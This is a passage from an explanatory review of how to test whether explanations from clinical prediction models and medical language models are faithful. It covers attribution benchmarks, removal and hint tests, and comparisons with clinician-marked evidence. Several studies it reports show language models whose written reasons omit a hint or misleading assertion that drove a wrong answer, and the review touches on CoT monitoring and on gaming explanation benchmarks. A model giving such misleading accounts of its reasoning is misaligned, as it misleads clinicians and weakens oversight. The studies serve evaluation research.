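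Another solution is to retrain the model after each removal, so that it learns from records with the gaps in them. However, this tests a new model instead of the one used on the ward, and it may not distinguish between attribution methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) used retraining to compare five attribution methods on two non-medical tabular datasets. The methods' scores were all around 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01 on each dataset.

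Removing correlated inputs one at a time can understate their importance, even when every value is realistic. Since creatinine and urine output both reflect kidney function, the network can use one when the other is missing. Suppose that removing creatinine lowers the prediction by 0.02, removing urine output also lowers it by 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 0.12. Someone who only removed them separately would conclude that kidney function hardly affects the prediction. Clinicians can group the inputs that measure the same organ so that the evaluator can remove each group together.

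Inputs that push the prediction in opposite directions can also mask each other's influence. If one raises the predicted risk by 0.20 and another lowers it by 0.20, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a rationale that correctly highlights the two most influential inputs has a comprehensiveness of 0. Jang and colleagues avoid this by removing inputs one at a time and adding up the absolute changes in the prediction, which would total 0.40 in this example.

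The methods ranked differently on Jang and colleagues' new cumulative score than on comprehensiveness. On the MIMIC-III task, ContraLSP had the second-highest comprehensiveness of 14 methods but the lowest cumulative score. Integrated Gradients had a comprehensiveness near zero but the second-highest cumulative score. The method that Jang and colleagues were introducing had the highest, so independent tests would be welcome, but the cancellation they describe follows from the arithmetic. They also warn that an attribution method could inflate the cumulative score by alternating inputs that raise and lower the prediction.

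Developers can also game the standard scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that improves a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or highlights on ordinary inputs. The procedure manipulates the model's confidence on the altered inputs that the test uses. A hospital that relies on these scores when buying a model should therefore run the test itself, with a replacement value that the vendor did not choose.

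### Six attribution methods on hospital records

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for clinical prediction models. Their networks predicted death, length of stay (220,853 samples), and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (179,945 samples). For each task they trained StageNet, which reads a patient's history in sequence; a Transformer, which relies on attention; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. This gave nine pairings of network and task. They computed attributions for about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because the slowest methods could not handle more.

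The six methods included Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference patient back through the network, layer by layer. GIM adjusts gradients to account for attention layers that compensate when part of their input changes. The Chefer method weights attention maps by their gradients, so it applies only to the six pairings that involve attention. The baseline was a random ranking.

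Fan and colleagues multiplied comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency) to get a single score. Rationale A would score 0.55 × 0.94 = 0.52, and rationale B would score 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.23. Each cell below gives the number of pairings in which the row method scored higher than the column method.

| | Chefer | Integrated Gradients | Kernel SHAP | GIM | DeepLIFT | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
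| Chefer | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 of 6 | – | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 0 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | – | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | – | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

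In the last column, the Chefer method, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP outperformed random ranking in every pairing. DeepLIFT and LIME did worse than random in three pairings each, and GIM did worse in two. DeepLIFT did worse only with networks that use attention. A hospital that displayed attributions from DeepLIFT, LIME or GIM without testing them could be showing clinicians highlights that are worse than random.

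The ranking of the top methods is less certain. The Chefer method beat Integrated Gradients in four of six pairings, which could easily be chance, and the counts do not show how large the differences were. Fan and colleagues attribute one of the Chefer method's weaker results to a badly trained Transformer, which predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, against 59% for StageNet. LIME may have done poorly partly because it was set to learn from only 200 altered copies of each patient's data.

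The methods also differed in speed. Explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, which works out to roughly 40 hours, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, or roughly 3 hours. Fan and colleagues therefore advise against Kernel SHAP and LIME for networks like these. That advice makes sense for auditing a whole population, but a clinician at the bedside could tolerate the roughly eight seconds per patient that Kernel SHAP takes. For bedside use, the stronger objection to both methods is that they were less faithful than Integrated Gradients.

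Fan and colleagues have published their code, but their article doesn't state which fractions of the inputs they removed or what value replaced them. Because the replacement value can matter so much, their ranking is a reason to shortlist the Chefer method and Integrated Gradients and then test both on the hospital's own model. The methods and scores are available in PyHealth, a free toolkit that Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *PyHealth 2.0*.

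No clinician judged any of the attributions, so a method could rank first in this table by faithfully showing that a network relies on the day of the week.

### When methods disagree about the same patient

A win count describes a method's average performance, but a clinician looks at one patient at a time. In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined explanations for individual patients from two Australian datasets. One model predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and another whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They used SHAP on boosted decision trees and a neural network. On the network, they also used deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the prediction back through the layers.

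The preprint *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) reports how often different explanation methods agreed. For deterioration, the methods gave the same top input for 84% of patients, the same top two, in either order, for 20%, and the same top three for fewer than 3%. For readmission, they gave the same top input for 55% and the same top two for under 1%. Many displays list three reasons, and such a list would almost always change if the developer switched methods.

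Those figures overstate the disagreement between methods. Some of the explanations came from different models, and a tree model and a neural network may use different inputs, so both explanations could be faithful. Vital signs also overlap. One explanation might include oxygen saturation and another the oxygen flow rate, when both reflect the same failing lungs. For this reason, the clinician on the team advised against comparing the exact order of the top inputs.

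Brankovic and colleagues also compared the top input with the vital sign that later set off the alert. The two matched in 47% to 80% of cases. In the published article, they conclude that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may help developers find faults. However, this comparison does not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The lowest figure came from the tree model, whose top input was often the patient's length of stay. Length of stay can never set off an alert, but if the model relied on it, an explanation that named it was correct. When the researchers left out patients with an administrative top input, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80%, so the low figure may reflect the model more than SHAP.

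Agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness either. In Conti and colleagues' diabetes data, SHAP and LIME shared 84% of their top four inputs, but with only eight inputs, two random lists of four would share 50% on average. Conti and colleagues' own method shared only 46% to 57% of its top four with the other methods, close to chance, yet it had the highest comprehensiveness, at 0.54 against 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME. When two methods disagree about a patient, the evaluator can remove each one's top inputs and compare how far the prediction falls, as with rationales A and B.

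### Randomising the model

A check that takes less work can catch attributions that barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images. If a heatmap looks the same after either change, it cannot explain what the original network learned.

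Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their heatmaps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, so a person comparing the pictures by eye could have missed that the pattern of positive and negative values had gone.

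The intensive-care unit could run the same test by scrambling its network's weights. If the screen still displays "lactate and mean arterial pressure," it is probably just highlighting the patient's abnormal results.

Whether a method fails the randomisation test may depend partly on the test images. With a single object on a plain background, almost any heatmap will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a randomised network. Passing is also weak evidence that a method highlights the right inputs, because its maps can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong ones.

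*Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), proposes a framework for medical AI that still includes randomisation, alongside tests that remove inputs singly or in sequence. The framework would check explanations first for stability under small changes to the input, then for plausibility, and last for faithfulness, dropping any method that fails a check. That order is risky for the Saturday patient, because the hospital might reject a method as implausible for highlighting the weekend before anyone discovered that the network had relied on it.

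## Testing whether a language model's written reasons drove its answer

Suppose the intensive-care unit now tries a language model, which reads the Saturday patient's notes and returns a risk of 0.80 with a paragraph about shock and failing kidneys. Unlike an attribution, the paragraph contains no scores to rank and test. The model generates the paragraph word by word, just as it generates the risk estimate, so the paragraph is a second output and not a measurement of how the model produced the estimate.

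Written reasons can be unfaithful, and they can also cite evidence that does not exist. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) asked two language models to support their predictions with word-for-word quotations from clinical-trial protocols, but could not find 16% to 19% of the quotations in them.

### Removing a finding from the question

One test, concept ablation, removes the findings that the model cited, one at a time:

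1. Ask the model for an answer and the findings that support it.
2. Delete one of those findings from the question and ask again.
3. Restore it and repeat with each of the others.
4. Divide the number of deletions that changed the answer by the number of findings cited.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran this test on six models with 150 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions that Bedi and colleagues also used. One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. Citing five concepts, GPT-4o-mini answered that further tests would show low parathyroid hormone because the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosomal deletion that can impair the parathyroid glands.

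| Concept removed | Answer afterwards | Counted as driving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies (the single vessel) | Changed | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. However, the last two concepts are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed. It is unclear what the researchers could have deleted for these two, so those changes may be due to chance. The score would be 1/3 if only the three findings in the case were counted.

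Across all models and questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language.

Some of the article's figures are slightly inconsistent. The reported average score is 0.233, but the six models' scores average 0.25, as do the scores for correct and incorrect answers when weighted by the number of each (716 and 184). The stability of DeepSeek-R1's explanations is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. MedGemma's difference between correct and incorrect answers is described in a note as non-significant, although the p-value in the table above it is 0.01. These errors don't change the finding that most deletions left the answer unchanged, but they make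 it unsafe to interpret small differences between models.

### Rewording the question without removing anything

Language models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the deleted finding. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each question that kept all the clinical details. For the newborn question, one of the three changed the answer to a deletion on chromosome 5.

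The study treats paraphrasing as a separate test of robustness, but it also provides a rough baseline for the deletions.

| Model | Answers changed by rewording | Answers changed by removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% |
| MedGemma | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 51% | 28% |

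For the last three models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question without deleting anything. Rewording alters every sentence, so it is a bigger edit than deleting a phrase. A fairer baseline would be to delete an uncited finding of similar length or to ask the original question again. When Bolla and colleagues repeated each question ten times with some randomness switched on, OpenBioLLM gave a consistent answer in 73% of runs.

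This variation could also explain part of the gap between correct and incorrect answers. When a model has low confidence in an answer, the answer is more likely to change, whatever the evaluator deletes, and more likely to be wrong. Scores were higher on questions that a model answered less consistently (the rank correlation between consistency and score was −0.466).

### Removing the evidence behind one reasoning step

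Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA questions. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and copied the exact words from the question that supported each step. The researchers then replaced the words supporting a step with a redaction mark and asked the question again. They did not edit the reasoning itself.

They call the share of removals that changed the answer, averaged over questions, the causal density:

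causal density = (1/N) × sum over questions of (removals that changed the answer / number of steps)

If one of five removals changes the answer to the first question, and none of four changes the answer to the second, the causal density is (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10. All three models scored about 0.10. The damage rate is the share of removals that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and the rescue rate is the share that turned a wrong answer into the correct one.

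| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy after removals | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Causal density | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Damage rate | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rescue rate | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The removals harmed more answers than they helped, so accuracy fell for all three models. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removals made about 4.6 of its correct answers wrong (a damage rate of 5%) and about 2.5 of its wrong answers correct (a rescue rate of 31%). Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed because the rescue rates are higher than the damage rates, but the two rates have very different denominators. They treat this conclusion as likely evidence, though not proof, that the models made up their reasons afterwards.

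The rescue rates are also imprecise, since they come from only 8 to 14 wrong answers per model. The article gives Claude's fall in accuracy as 0.01 in the text and 0.08 in a table. Claude's damage and rescue rates imply a fall of about 0.08, matching the table.

### When several findings each suffice

Both studies treat a reason as unused if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. That inference fails when the question contains more evidence than the model needs, just as removing creatinine alone understated the influence of kidney function.

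A hypothetical model diagnoses shock whenever a patient has high lactate, low arterial pressure or low urine output. For a patient with all three, its rationale cites all three. Removing any one of them doesn't change the diagnosis, because either of the others is enough, so the rationale scores 0/3 even though it is accurate.

An example in Afolabi and colleagues' appendix shows the same problem. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but his several hospital stays for bacterial infections are still in the next sentence. His silver hair and unusual white blood cells also suggest the same diagnosis.

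If redundant evidence lowers the scores, easy questions should score lowest, because several clues in them usually lead to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues found this pattern. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the 102 questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. But the same pattern would appear if models took shortcuts on easy questions, as Bolla and colleagues suggest, or if the answers varied randomly.

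Removing all the cited findings at once would help to separate these explanations. If the findings were redundant, the answer should change more often than it does after removing the same number of uncited findings. If the written reasons did not drive the answer, it should change no more often. Neither study included this test, though both recommend removing several items together in future work.

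Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) provide the closest medical evidence in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*. They hid different combinations of eight findings in 500 cases and recorded how strongly five small open models preferred each diagnosis. Single findings accounted for only 18% of the strength of the largest effects, and adding pairs raised this to 46%. Testing one finding at a time also missed all 11 combinations that medical reviewers judged invalid, such as those in which the absence of recent travel made a model favour an asthma attack. Those 11 came from the analysis of up to three findings, so the comparison favours that analysis, but it still shows that removing one finding at a time can miss invalid combinations.

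An evaluator can also score a factor's necessity and sufficiency separately. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) calls a factor necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while hiding the other factors preserves the output. In the invented shock model, each sign has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The study tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on choosing financial advisers for clients and rating the risk of prompts. The models' rankings of their own top three reasons correlated only moderately with either measure (0.35 to 0.58). In more than half of the adviser answers, a factor the model had not cited scored higher than the lowest-scoring factor it had cited.

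Another approach is to change a fact in the question and check both the new reasoning and the new answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models with edits such as replacing "acute" with "chronic". When Llama-3.1-8B was asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, its reasoning was still about the acute form. After 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer alone is weak evidence about faithfulness. Reasoning that does not mention the edit is more suspicious, although a faithful rationale can also leave out a detail that doesn't matter.

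Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning directly. Corrupting it did not change accuracy, which suggests that the answers did not depend on it. However, the models could still see the question and may have solved it from scratch.

### Measuring graded effects

Recording only whether the most common answer changed discards a lot of information. Suppose a model diagnoses shock in 90 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 after the evaluator removes the lactate result. The most common answer is still shock, so the evaluator would record no effect, although the lactate result clearly mattered.

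Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compare the whole distribution of answers before and after removing a concept. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If p is the share of runs that gave an answer before the removal and q the share afterwards:

effect = sum over answers of q × ln(q/p)

For the lactate example, this gives 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31.

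They then measure how often the model's explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects, so it is high when a model mentions influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. The score also falls when explanations omit influential concepts. The two removal studies above could not penalise such omissions because they removed only evidence that the models had cited.

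One question describes a 19-year-old woman with an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. The concept with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers was her mental state on arrival (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. The score for this question was −0.27.

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the study doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 is more faithful. To limit the number of runs, Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per question and used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

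Measuring graded effects reduces the redundancy problem but doesn't remove it. If each of three findings makes the diagnosis certain on its own, removing one doesn't shift the distribution. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts overlap. In one question, the language model that identified the concepts listed the patient's symptoms and his reason for the visit separately, but both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. Removing a concept can also make a question incoherent. One edit deleted an ultrasound finding but left in the question of which cells "this adnexal mass" came from.

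Shen avoided two of these problems by deleting all the cited passages at once and comparing the result with deleting the same number of random passages of the same length. This is the comprehensiveness test applied to written reasons. The models predicted, with a probability, whether each of 250 clinical trials would finish or stop early. Deleting the cited passages moved GPT-5.6-terra's probability 1.2 times as much as deleting random ones, and deepseek-v4-flash's 1.4 times as much. For 37% of the trials, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability with all its cited passages deleted.

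Shen ran the same test on a simple model whose reasons are the largest terms in its own formula. It scored 2.6, so the test can detect reasons that are faithful by construction. But when the task was to estimate the number of participants, all three models scored between 1.8 and 1.9. The same language model's written reasons can therefore be nearly uninformative on one task and much more informative on another.

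### Adding a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's written reasons omit something that influenced its answer. The evaluator inserts a hint that favours a wrong answer, then records how often the model adopts that answer and how often its reasons mention the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. The models' accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. Claude's reasons acknowledged the hint in 51 of 100 cases, and the other two models' reasons never did. Claude followed the hint about as often when its reasons acknowledged it (80.4%) as when they did not (79.6%).

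The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for phrases that contained the word "hint", so they may have missed some. The hint was also very blunt, and a model that accepts a stated answer may only be following what looks like an instruction. Even so, supporting that answer with a medical argument that omits the hint is misleading. A subtler cue, making option B the correct answer in all the worked examples, had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

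In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a much larger test, with 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong option 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion. An assertion from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one from the patient raised it by 4.

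They also compared the response that a user sees with the longer reasoning trace that some models write first. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the misleading assertion was missing from 87% of GPT-5.4's responses and 93% of those from gpt-oss-120b, an open model. But it was missing from only 2% to 6% of gpt-oss-120b's traces. A second language model checking for misled answers caught 78% of them from an open trace when it was told what to look for, but at most 32% from any response. Commercial providers generally withhold the full trace, so a clinician would usually see only the response.

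A model can mention a hint without relying on it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) presents hints as ordinary clinical context, such as a colleague's opinion, and grades whether the model uses the hint, mentions it only to check an answer it had already reached, mentions it but answers differently, or never mentions it.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's written reasons omit a hint it was given. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short account of a complex calculation has to leave things out, so reasons that omit the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they allowed models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

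An experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad partly supports them. They took 40 reasoning traces in which a small open model had followed a misleading sentence without mentioning it, cut each trace at various points, and attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence. The model still moved towards the wrong answer as the attached part grew longer. The misleading sentence was therefore influencing the answer through the written reasoning, which never mentioned it. The omission is still serious for a clinician, who needs to know if a diagnosis came from a colleague's guess in the notes before she treats it as independent support for that guess.

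### Readers, newer models and patient records

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. On a five-point scale, physicians rated medical accuracy at 4.03 for ChatGPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. Lay ratings of trustworthiness hardly differed, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83 in the same order. Lay people tended to trust Gemini's replies more when they were more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but for ChatGPT-5 trust and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.03). The panels were small, and the ratings measure the quality of the replies, not their faithfulness.

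OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in that study, and most of the models in the other removal tests on medical questions are older or smaller. Results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-terra suggest that the problem persists in newer models, but its size varies so much with the task that a hospital cannot assume a published score applies to its own model.

None of these experiments used the records of a hospital's own patients. Most used exam questions. The closest to real records were the 400 cases, written in the style of case reports, that Liao and colleagues added to their main dataset. Jiang and colleagues found no version of Afolabi's test for free-text answers or for records that follow a patient over time. Redundancy would be worse in such records, because doctors often copy a diagnosis from one progress note to the next. To test whether "sepsis"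 drove a prediction, an evaluator would have to remove every mention of it, along with the antibiotics and blood cultures that imply it.

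## Comparing rationales with evidence marked by clinicians

A rationale that passes the removal tests may still include reasons that clinicians consider irrelevant. To check for this, a developer can have clinicians mark the evidence in each patient's record and then measure plausibility by calculating how much a rationale overlaps with their marks. Clinicians only have to mark each record once, because the developer can use the same marks to compare several attribution methods.

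### Marking the evidence

1. Decide whether the clinicians should mark enough evidence to justify the conclusion or all the evidence for it.
2. Give at least two clinicians the record and the conclusion they have to support, such as "high risk of death", but not the model's rationale.
3. Have each clinician mark the evidence alone.
4. Ask them to settle their disagreements, or keep each clinician's marks as a separate set.
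5. Calculate the overlap between the marks and each rationale, and between the marks and random rationales of the same length.

Clinicians have to mark the evidence before they see the model's rationale, because a highlighted word can influence what they then consider important. McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024) took a similar precaution in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, where clinicians estimated how likely each diagnosis was before seeing the model's predictions.

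When markers settle their disagreements, the final set of marks can hide how much they differed. In *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders marked the words in hospital records that justified each billing code. Two teams of two coders began with three charts, which each coder marked independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53 in one team and 0.24 in the other. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The higher figures show that the coders could agree on charts they had discussed, but not that they would agree on a new one.

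### Calculating the overlap

Let R be the inputs named in the rationale and M the inputs that the clinicians marked:

precision = (number in both R and M) / (number in R)

recall = (number in both R and M) / (number in M)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

intersection over union = (number in both R and M) / (number in R or M or both)

For the Saturday patient, suppose the clinicians mark lactate, arterial pressure, creatinine and urine output.

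| | Rationale A | Rationale B | Three random inputs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs named | Lactate, arterial pressure, weekend admission | Lactate, arterial pressure, creatinine | Any three of the six |
| Precision | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.42 |

Rationale B gets the highest overlap score possible with three inputs, while A scores no better than random inputs. In the removal test, A scored higher, with a comprehensiveness of 0.55 against 0.30 for B. Both rationales explain the same prediction by the same network, so B's higher overlap is not evidence in the network's favor. B overlaps more because its attribution method selected creatinine instead of weekend admission. If the hospital chose its attribution method by overlap, it would display B, and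 the physicians would not discover that the network relies on the day of admission.

F1 and intersection over union (IoU) always rank two rationales for the same patient in the same order, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). But F1 is higher except when both scores are 0 or 1, so an F1 from one study should not be compared with an IoU from another.

For images, the evaluator counts pixels. Suppose a radiologist outlines an area of pneumonia covering 400 pixels, and the bright part of the heatmap covers 600 pixels, 300 of them inside the outline. The intersection over union is 300/700, or 0.43. This figure depends on how bright a pixel must be to count. The pointing test avoids choosing a brightness threshold by checking only whether the brightest pixel is inside the outline, and its score is the share of images where it is. However, the test ignores the rest of the heatmap and is easy to pass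 when the outlined area is large. If an enlarged heart fills a quarter of the image, a random pixel will fall inside it 25% of the time.

### Diagnosis codes in hospital notes

Hospitals convert each patient's notes into standard diagnosis and procedure codes, mostly for billing. Many models now suggest these codes and highlight the text that supports them.

For an early evaluation in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) asked one physician to judge four snippets of text for each of 100 predicted codes. Each snippet was four words long, with five words of context on either side. One came from the attention weights of the team's own network, two came from other models, and the fourth came from a text search for the phrase most similar to the code's official description. The physician did not know which method had produced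 which snippet.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Text search | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The text search did about as well as the attention weights, although it had a small advantage because the researchers left out cases where it found nothing. The search didn't use a model, so any match between the snippets the physician approved and a model's actual reasons would be a coincidence.

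The physician rated snippets that the methods had already extracted instead of marking evidence in the notes beforehand, so each new method would need a new round of ratings. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) notes that this evaluation is hard to replicate and works around the problem by training a classifier to imitate the physician's ratings.

The MDACE dataset removed the need for such workarounds. Coders marked sufficient evidence for each code in 302 charts, for a total of 3,934 passages. In 52 charts, a second team tried to mark all the evidence and marked 5,563 passages. Cheng and colleagues compared the marks with a network's attention weights before and after training that attention on some of the marks. They reported F1 under four matching rules.

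| What counts as a match | Ordinary attention | Attention trained on marks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage, same place | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Single words, same place | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Whole passage, anywhere | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Single words, anywhere | 0.48 | 0.57 |

The same highlights from the trained network score 0.28 or 0.57, depending on the scoring rule. In a sample of 50 marks, the network exactly reproduced 30 of the 33 one-word marks but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". A coder checking the highlights would probably find the shorter highlight good enough.

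Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anatomy of Evidence* that highlights were often reasonable even when they didn't overlap with the coder's marks. They examined two later models on 586 marked passages, and the better one highlighted at least one marked word in roughly 80% of cases. Two of the researchers read the highlights that contained no marked words and judged that about half had the same meaning as the coder's mark. This is a rough estimate, because the two had only basic medical knowledge and judged the words without their context.

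Such misses happen partly because coders usually marked a single passage per code, even when the notes mentioned the condition several times. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) therefore built a dataset of 150 discharge summaries with about 2.4 marked passages per code, twice as many as in MDACE. They compared the marks with the attention weights of three coding models and with passages selected by language models. When the comparison counted single words anywhere in the text, Gemini 2 Flash's passages had an F1 of 0.37, while the attention weights scored between 0.07 and 0.09.

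This comparison is less informative than it looks. The attention rationales contained 200 words or word fragments per code, whereas the annotators marked about 13, so even a rationale that included all 13 would have an F1 of only about 0.12. Gemini also had a different task, because the researchers told it the code and asked it to find supporting text. Its score therefore measures how well it searches a note, not whether it can explain another model's prediction.

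A system can also learn to mark text as the annotators do. When Li and colleagues showed Gemini examples of the marks for high blood pressure, its F1 for that code rose from 0.32 to 0.66. In Cheng and colleagues' development data, training attention on the marks raised the overlap from 0.32 to 0.37, while the F1 for the codes stayed at 0.58. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, partly on MDACE's marks, to quote its evidence before giving each code, and they report that its quotations align closely with human marks. The training would be expected to produce this alignment whether or not the quotations influence the codes.

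### Chest X-rays and the pointing test

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions, using intersection over union and the pointing test. Other radiologists marked the same images, which showed how closely experts agree. A heatmap cannot reasonably be expected to match the outlines better than a second radiologist does.

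GradCAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between GradCAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, because GradCAM produces coarse maps, and some may come from the model. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain inserted to treat it. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would then be faithful to the network but would miss the radiologist's outline. A low overlap score therefore doesn't show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault.

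Saporta and colleagues also found that GradCAM's heatmaps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident. This is of limited use to a radiologist who can already see the model's confidence. She would benefit more if a poor match indicated that the prediction was wrong.

### Sixteen heatmap methods and five guidelines

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, tested whether heatmaps give that warning. (This is a different team from the one that checked GPT-4V's reasons.) They drew on a study with 30 neurosurgeons to propose five guidelines for explanations:

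1. Clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge.
2. It is relevant to how they reason about a case.
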